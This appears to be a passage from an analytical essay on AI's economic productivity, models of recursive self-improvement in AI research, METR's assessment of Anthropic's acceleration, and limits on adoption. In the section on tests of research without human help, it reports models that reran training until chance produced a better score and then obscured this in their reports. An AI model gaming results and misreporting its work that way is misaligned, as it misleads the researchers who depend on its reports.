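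The correction can be large. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting hidden assets connected with computers would put American TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. They inferred the value of the hidden assets partly from share prices, so an overvalued stock market would exaggerate the correction. In the same version, they found that hidden investment related to AI was still small but growing.

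### AI at the level of tasks and companies

Controlled trials give the clearest evidence of AI's effect, because researchers randomly assign who may use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) summarises trials in which programmers with AI finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster. But in a study of experienced open-source programmers working on real projects, those with AI took 19% longer. That study used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The trials end when the task is finished, so they cannot measure whether the company sells more or better software.

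He and colleagues followed a whole company for much longer. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software firm told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, usually reviewed by another programmer. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

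Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows with experience, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

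The gain grew with experience. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and doubled only after roughly nine months. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review grew to cover 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure would miss some kinds of poor quality.

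AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was only 12% and was not statistically significant. Old code may restrict AI much as factories' old drive shafts restricted electric motors. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, which could explain some of the difference.

This company was a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and managers keen on the technology, so he and colleagues suggest treating its results as an upper bound for the industry. In a wider sample of 160,097 developers, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' contributions of online code by only 3.6%. The smaller gain probably reflects earlier tools as well as more typical users.

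### From more code to more software

More code is useful only if it leads to software people want. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. It compared users of each generation of AI tools with similar developers.

| Stage of production | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
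| Coding activity, autocomplete tools | 40% |
| Coding activity, with interactive agents as well | 140% |
| Coding activity, with autonomous agents as well | 180% |
| Number of projects, all three kinds of tool | 50% |
| Software releases, all three kinds of tool | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Most of the extra coding therefore did not reach customers.

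They explain the loss by "weak links", the human steps that AI does not speed up, such as deciding what to build and testing whether it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, and a high one would mean that more AI could easily make up for less human work. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for output:

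Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work done with AI, H is the human work around it, and both start at 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, with H unchanged raises output, Y, to about 1.24. Even unlimited A would raise it only to 1.26. On this calculation, better coding tools would add almost nothing more unless companies also sped up or removed the human steps.

The estimate describes how people worked with the tools of the time, and companies can change how they work. Factory owners who used group drive would also have seen only modest benefits from a better motor.

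### Profits and national output

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same as the 39% in McKinsey's 2025 survey. Over the same period, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the largest technology companies, according to *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

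Profit is a poor measure of productivity, though. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and competition forces them to cut their fees, their clients gain but the firms' profits may not change. McKinsey's figure also depends on executives' judgement. Futurism's *You'll Snort-Laugh When You Learn How Much AI Actually Added* cites a working paper in which companies perceived larger gains than economists could measure.

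National figures are even harder to interpret. American productivity has grown strongly, but Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, quoted in Futurism, attributes this to the business cycle and sees no evidence that AI has contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found AI had no meaningful effect on productivity across the economy, but found gains of around 30% in two areas of work, including software.

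Investment in AI is separate from productivity. A new data centre adds to spending, but the imported chips in it count as another country's output. Goldman therefore expected AI investment to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to American growth in 2026.

### Goldman's comparison with the computer

In July 2026 the Goldman economist Elsie Peng compared AI with the computer investment of the 1980s and 1990s. She measured how productivity in American industries changed after they spent more on computers and telecoms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports a small drag for the first four years, statistically significant gains only after eight, and a peak of about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, the 0.6 points is the effect of a one-point rise in the share of such equipment in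 an industry's capital, so it is not a forecast for the whole economy.

Lichtenberg counts from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and concludes that gains might arrive around 2030 and peak around 2034. But Peng appears to count from the date of the investment, and companies made most of their AI investment after 2022. On her timetable, money spent in 2026 would bring clear gains in about 2034 and its largest gains in 2038. The chips would be obsolete by then, so any benefit would have to come from the software and working methods companies had developed around them.

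Peng also estimates that each dollar of computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment. About two-thirds of that went on software and databases, and the rest on reorganising work. Companies did not greatly increase their spending on reorganisation until the mid-1990s, and the industries that redesigned their work most thoroughly gained the most.

AI hardware is growing faster as a share of capital than computer hardware did at the same stage, but reorganisation appears to be growing more slowly than in the 1990s. Peng measures reorganisation by the pay of the employees who carry it out, which misses some of it. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies that American companies will spend about $280 billion on AI-related intangibles in 2026. Four technology companies plan to invest $725 billion, so this is about 39 cents per dollar of hardware. The comparison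 is rough because those companies serve customers worldwide and also use their data centres for other work, but 39 cents is far below $1.70.

Two months earlier, according to Semafor, Goldman's economists were more positive. They said that spending on software and reorganisation was rising alongside spending on hardware, and that accountants were hiding productivity gains by treating this spending as a cost. Both notes can be right if reorganisation is growing quickly from a low level. Some apparent reorganisation may also not be real. Amazon employees were reportedly giving the company's in-house AI agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores.

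Peng's note includes reasons to expect a shorter lag for AI. Computer chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, whereas the cost of using an AI model has fallen much faster than the price of a personal computer did. The internet was of little use until many people had joined it, but a company can benefit from AI even if its suppliers and customers don't use it. Companies still have to retrain staff and redesign their work, however.

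### A shorter lag, or too early to measure?

National statistics could not yet detect a moderate effect. American productivity growth varies by roughly one percentage point around its average from year to year. An acceleration stands out only when it is about twice the standard error of the new average, which gives a simple rule for the number of years needed:

years needed ≈ (2 / acceleration in percentage points)²

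The computer boom raised growth by about 0.9 percentage points, an acceleration that would take five years of data to detect. An acceleration of 0.3 points would take 44 years to detect. The four years of data since ChatGPT's launch are enough to detect an acceleration of one point or more.

AI has probably not had an effect that large. Narayanan cites an estimate that workers use AI for no more than 3.5% of their hours. If AI saved 30% of that time, it would have freed about 1% of all working time over four years, or roughly 0.25 percentage points a year. Tripling the share of hours would raise this to about 0.8 points a year, still below what the statistics could detect.

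We would therefore see no clear national effect yet whether AI's lag is 8 years or 40. Observers of the personal computer in 1985, or of electric power in 1886, would have found none either. Company data are more informative. They show that some programmers can double one measure of their output within a year, but that much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers.

AI's effect on productivity may appear in industry figures before it appears in national ones. Peng expects the first gains in information, professional services, insurance and finance. Productivity in these industries was already growing faster than average before ChatGPT, so it is more useful to compare each industry with its own earlier trend. For AI's lag to be shorter than the personal computer's 15 years, AI would have to speed up national productivity growth before 2037.

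## Measurements and models of AI speeding up AI research

After spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, METR estimated that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up its own development. The pace may not keep rising, because research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

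### Feedback in earlier eras

Earlier technologies also helped to produce more of themselves. In the eighteenth century, steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners reach more coal to burn in steam engines. Railways carried the iron and coal needed for more railways, and for decades engineers have used computers to design computer chips.

None of these feedback loops led to runaway acceleration. Steam engines made coal cheaper, but cheap coal did little to speed up improvements to engines, which depended on skilled engineers and precise metalworking. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell by 60% in the roughly eighty years after Watt's patent. Railways made it cheaper to build more railways, but a second line between two towns earned less than the first. The feedback mostly led people to build more, and did much less to speed up improvements in the technology.

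Chip design is a closer parallel to AI because computers help with the research itself. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, or about 15% more with each of the roughly 21 doublings in between. Design software made engineers more productive, but chip companies still needed more researchers.

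The loop could be stronger for AI, which can do some of the research work that was scarce in the earlier cases. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies, whereas a new engineer needs years of education. These advantages must still outweigh the rising difficulty of the research.

### A simple condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI capability, C, grows at the yearly rate

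g = k × C^(γ − β)

The constant k reflects the available human researchers and computers, which this model holds fixed. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder, and γ measures how much research effort better AI adds. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(β − γ) times as long as the last.

If β is 1 and AI adds nothing, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table gives the length of later doublings relative to the first, with β still at 1.

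| Doubling | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.41 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Fifth | 4.0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Tenth | 22.6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| All ten together | 75 | 10 | 5.8 |

With γ at 0.5, progress slows down, but ten doublings take only 75 times as long as the first, compared with 1,023 times if AI adds nothing. AI can therefore make research much faster than it would be without AI, even if progress doesn't accelerate.

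With γ at 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The total for endless doublings is

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 1 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 7.7

If the first doubling took a year, capability would become infinite before the end of the eighth year. This is physically impossible, so something missing from the model, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes, would have to stop the acceleration first. The equation does not show when that would happen.

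### The loops in AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break γ down into steps that researchers could measure. Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are university economists. Because "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has several conflicting definitions, they instead ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This differs from full automation because a company could hand all its research to AI and its progress could still slow if new ideas became hard enough to find.

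Cunningham and colleagues start their model with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. In the first loop, existing algorithms can make better ones easier to find by providing ideas to build on, or harder to find by using up the easy discoveries. In the second, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms.

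In the model, the strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.8%, the core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the first loop has a strength of 0.3, adding the two gives a total of 0.7. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total exceeds 1.

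This is the same condition as γ > β in the simple model, where γ is the strength of the core loop and β is 1 minus the strength of the first loop. In the example, β is 0.7 and γ is 0.4, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 23% longer than the last. Because the strengths of the links are multiplied together, one weak link can stop the acceleration even if the others are strong.

Several shortages could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. AI may be able to write and run experiments but lack the judgement to choose good ones, which would leave human researchers as the bottleneck. Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Good training data may run short as well. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training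 runs, so a company that could not get more chips would gain less from them.

Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps, each taking 50 hours, and AI can speed up only the second. Even if AI reduced the second step to almost nothing, the total would fall only from 100 hours to about 50. A researcher measuring progress would see rapid acceleration while the second step was getting faster, and then the acceleration would stop.

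Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capability, useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, useful in the rest of the economy. The core loop depends only on narrow capability. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. AI research could then speed up without the wider economy speeding up as much.

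Revenue creates another feedback loop, since better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. This can happen within a single company long before national output changes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rises even if neither company speeds up.

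### Why the core loop seemed too weak

To estimate the strength of the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. A difference of one point separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × effort added per index point × index response to efficiency > 1

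They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Each point would therefore have to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

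No study measures that effect directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In February 2025, researchers had no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

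The product of the three terms is then 0.56, well below 1. If β is 1 and staff and computing power are held fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the last. The true product could be even lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' time is only one input to research.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to research to 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, enough for acceleration. But it would imply that better algorithms alone add 15 index points a year, about as much as the best models have gained from algorithms and computing power together. Since computing power has also grown quickly, the threefold estimate fits the index better.

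A more serious weakness is that 9% is an average over 16 points. If engineers were 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the last six would have added about 16%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is probably growing and say their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

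### Delays and the limits of a loop

A loop that passes the threshold may still take years to have much effect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time needed to turn a research result into a better model. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity from better AI, χ is the share of that gain that survives checking, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and the effects of an improvement fade over successive development cycles. If χ rose to 0.8 because the company got better at checking and using AI's work, R would be 1.2 and the effects would grow.

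The effect of an improvement can multiply by no more than R in each cycle, however much the company spends on research. If the whole cycle takes τ years, this limits the growth rate to about ln(R)/τ. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 44% a year. The delay also rules out infinitely many doublings in a finite time, because research over the next six months has to use models that already exist.

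Burtsev expects σ to rise as researchers exhaust an approach, eventually bringing R back below 1. A new architecture or training method could raise the ceiling and start another burst. This pattern resembles Ge and colleagues' description of long-run progress as a series of S-curves.

Several companies can also form a feedback loop together. Suppose that two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and an improvement at either adds 0.4 through its effect on the other. Their combined R is 1.1, so their research can accelerate even though neither could achieve this alone. A low estimate of R for Anthropic would therefore not rule out acceleration across the industry.

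Burtsev simulated how much the feedback loop could speed up AI progress. He assumes that AI without feedback would match people at a broad range of tasks after 24 years and far surpass them after 96. Weak feedback, with R always below 1, reduces those times to 21 and 74 years. In his strongest case, both come within five years. These times are not forecasts, because he chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns and no data yet exist to estimate them. In a separate simulation, a shortage of computing infrastructure delays the use of better models even after researchers know how to build them.

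### Public measures of capability

Measures of AI capability can show whether progress has sped up, but not why. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer, at about four months in both *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026).

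That acceleration started in 2024, when developers were starting to train models to reason step by step. This training is a more likely cause than AI doing AI research, which probably came too late because the coding agents that could have helped much did not exist yet.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows little sign of further acceleration. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. However, the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so any gains in models that laboratories keep for their own use appear in the index later.

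METR's tests have a 16-hour limit, so its time horizons cannot reliably show a recent change of pace either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What the laboratories report

All the figures in this table come from the laboratories themselves, which can observe their own research directly but choose what to measure and publish. The figures on code and research decisions are from Favaro and Clark, and Cunningham and colleagues quote the OpenAI figure.

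| Measure | Change | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
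| Share of research computing used to run coding models | 100-fold in about six months, to July 2026 | OpenAI |

The figures on work led by Claude come from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. If taken at face value, and assuming Claude will eventually lead all the work, they imply a 10-to-90 time of about seven months, compared with about nine years for AI use among American businesses. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and two points from the start of a curve are weak evidence of its ceiling. People also still supervised the work that Claude led.

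OpenAI's figure measures how much computing power the company devotes to coding models. It suggests that OpenAI finds the models useful, but using 100 times as much computing power does not produce 100 times as many discoveries.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

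The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading and OpenAI's claim may both be right if AI is taking over well-defined tasks while making little progress on the rest. The steady rise of the Epoch index supports his doubts about a general acceleration but does not show what is happening inside the laboratories.

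### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to scores for unreleased models, information about how it trains them, and interviews with its researchers. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

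METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the report by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Allowing for problems with the data, it thought the overall pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

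Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to avoid speeding up other developers and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

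Progress in Anthropic's models sped up a lot while progress on the public index barely did, and there are three possible explanations. Some of Anthropic's best models were unreleased, so Epoch could not have tested them. Anthropic may also have started behind the leading models, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier. Or Anthropic's research may have been better suited to the tests in its own index than to those in Epoch's. Only the first explanation implies that the public index should soon start to rise faster.

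Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises it as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate achieved before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

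Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The numbers are too close to it to be sure. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The result therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic counts the whole acceleration or only the part due to AI.

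### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms normally provide half of it, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms provide two-thirds, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

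Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times. Since research has also become harder over the past year, she suggests that the current figure may be about 10 times.

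In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model similarly said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because Cotra chose round values for her model and the staff were guessing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people have difficulty judging their own speed-up.

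The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues can be updated with the new figures. The 12-fold figure was double the one staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If Anthropic's models were gaining about 30 points a year, twice the usual pace, they would have gained about ten points in four months. Each point would have added ln(2)/10, or about 7%, to productivity, which is still below the 15% threshold. If the two models were only four points apart, each point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

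Progress at Anthropic may therefore have doubled in speed without becoming self-sustaining, because the company also kept adding staff and computing power. A single year of faster growth is not enough to tell whether progress has become self-sustaining. A one-time improvement in research methods would raise the rate of progress once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would raise it again with every generation of models.

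Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This makes further acceleration more likely, but bottlenecks often become visible only when a process speeds up. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became a bottleneck only after programmers began producing far more code.

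### Tests of research without human help

Independent tests suggest that AI still depends on people for the hardest parts of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two leading models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI processor time and no internet access, and had to develop an idea, test it and write up the results.

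Neither model came close to matching the paper's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reports mostly obscured this. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training also failed to match it, so the models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them.

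In an earlier METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, AI agents reached a similar limit on a narrower task, speeding up the training of a small language model. Their first improvements were cheap, but after a few thousand dollars, further spending produced almost nothing. Human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still directed the research and AI mostly assisted. They cover only one paper and one engineering task, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. But if the loop has to run without people, the failures matter more than the time saved on coding. Misleading reports lower Burtsev's χ, because researchers have to check the work before they can use it.

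Some forecasters expect these limits to disappear quickly. In response to METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the team, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on a year of data from one company. Epoch plans to repeat and expand its experiment, which would provide a direct test.

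## Whether faster AI progress would bring faster use

If AI made 70% of the work of adopting a technology instant and left the other 30% at its old speed, adoption would be about 3.3 times faster. The 31 years that American canals took would shrink to about 9, and the railways' 55 to about 17. Better AI could therefore shorten a surge a great deal, but the economy would still change much more slowly than AI models do.

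The AI research loop gives companies better models, but the companies still have to put them to use. AI might do part of that work. Agents could integrate AI into existing firms, new firms built around AI could take customers from old ones, and robots could build factories and more robots.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for a process in which only some steps speed up:

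overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on steps that don't speed up, and s is how many times faster the other steps become. If f is 0.3 and s is 10, the whole process runs 2.7 times faster. Raising s to a million increases the overall speedup only to 3.3 times. The table gives the limits for several values of f, using the 10-to-90 times from earlier sections.

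| Share that stays slow | Greatest speed-up | Canals (31 years) | Factory electrification (36 years) | Railways (55 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 16 years | 18 years | 28 years |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 9 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |

The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what share of the time the slow steps take for AI. The nearest evidence is Elsie Peng's breakdown of the spending that accompanied computer hardware. If AI had made the software free and done nothing for reorganisation, about a third of that spending would have remained. But this is a share of spending, and the slow steps' share of the time could be larger or smaller.

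The formula also describes a single project, whereas a 10-to-90 time covers thousands of firms that start at different dates. Suppose the firms in an industry begin to adopt AI at even intervals over 30 years, and each takes three years to reorganise, so the last one finishes in year 33. If AI cuts the reorganisation to one year, the last one finishes in year 31. Each firm's project takes a third as long, but the industry finishes only 6% sooner. The largest time savings would come from persuading late adopters to start sooner.

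### Agents that fit AI into existing firms

With earlier technologies, people had to rearrange their work to suit the machine. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a newsletter essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's views, raises the possibility that AI will instead adapt to the job. An agent might read a company's manuals, connect its old databases and teach the staff. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, similarly expects AI workers to spread less like cars or trains and more like newly arrived skilled labourers, whom a company can hire without rebuilding its offices.

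If this happened, it would also bring in late adopters, many of which wait because they lack the expertise to use a new technology. But Binder is writing about AI that can do everything a skilled employee can, and he does not think current systems are close to that. For now, much of the integration needs people. AI as Normal Technology notes that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers, to help them use AI for tasks like deciding how much pesticide to apply.

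Telling an agent what to do can also take a lot of work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to write. Writing such a prompt in an ordinary company would be even harder, because much of what employees know about their work is not written down.

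An agent could learn these things as a new employee does, by watching and asking questions, and then pass them to copies of itself in every branch. Companies might not allow this, because the knowledge often includes trade secrets and customers' private information.

### New firms in place of old ones

AI use may spread even if slow firms don't change, provided faster ones can replace them. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on an economics blog, suggests that new firms could overtake established ones if AI makes them productive enough. Surveys that count firms could miss this change for a while. If one firm in ten relied on AI and those firms made half of all sales, such a survey would show 10% adoption, while one weighted by sales would show 50%.

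The substitution formula for cars and horses also shows how fast this could happen. If AI-based firms' sales grow at a yearly rate g₁ and other firms' sales grow at g₂, the AI-based firms' share of the market follows a logistic curve with

Δt = 4.39 / (g₁ − g₂)

If AI-based firms grew 20 percentage points a year faster than other firms, they would take 22 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market. With a gap of 50 points they would take about 9 years, and to do it in 5 they would need a sustained gap of 88 points. A few software start-ups grow that fast, but whole groups of firms rarely do.

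Some evidence supports this route. American companies got the most from electric motors in new factories, and AI has raised programmers' output more in new code than in old. Second Thoughts adds that some early adopters may ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. But a new bank or hospital needs licences, capital and premises before it can compete, however good its software is. The Census figures so far are also evidence against this route, because the largest firms use AI more than most smaller ones.

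### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in physical production driven by AI and robots. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories make copies of themselves, and finally machines build products atom by atom, which nobody can yet do on an industrial scale. They discuss the case for output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would impose. Weekly doubling for a year would multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion, so that pace could last only a short time.

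Binder's model is more modest and easier to examine. He starts with official US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He replaces human workers with robots and chips, which the economy must also produce. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow. In the model, output doubles in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result.

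A much simpler model shows which assumptions matter. Suppose machines do all the work, so that more machines always mean more output. Let s be the share of output that owners reinvest, v the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

growth = s/v − δ

The table assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Share reinvested (s) | Capital per unit of yearly output (v) | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
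|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 80% | 3 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 80% | 1 | 75% | 11 months |

In the top row, machines have replaced every worker, yet growth is about as slow as it is today. Explosive growth also requires that owners reinvest most of what they produce and that production need little capital. Binder argues that automation would lead owners to reinvest that much. People now consume about four-fifths of output partly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. On his figures, an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

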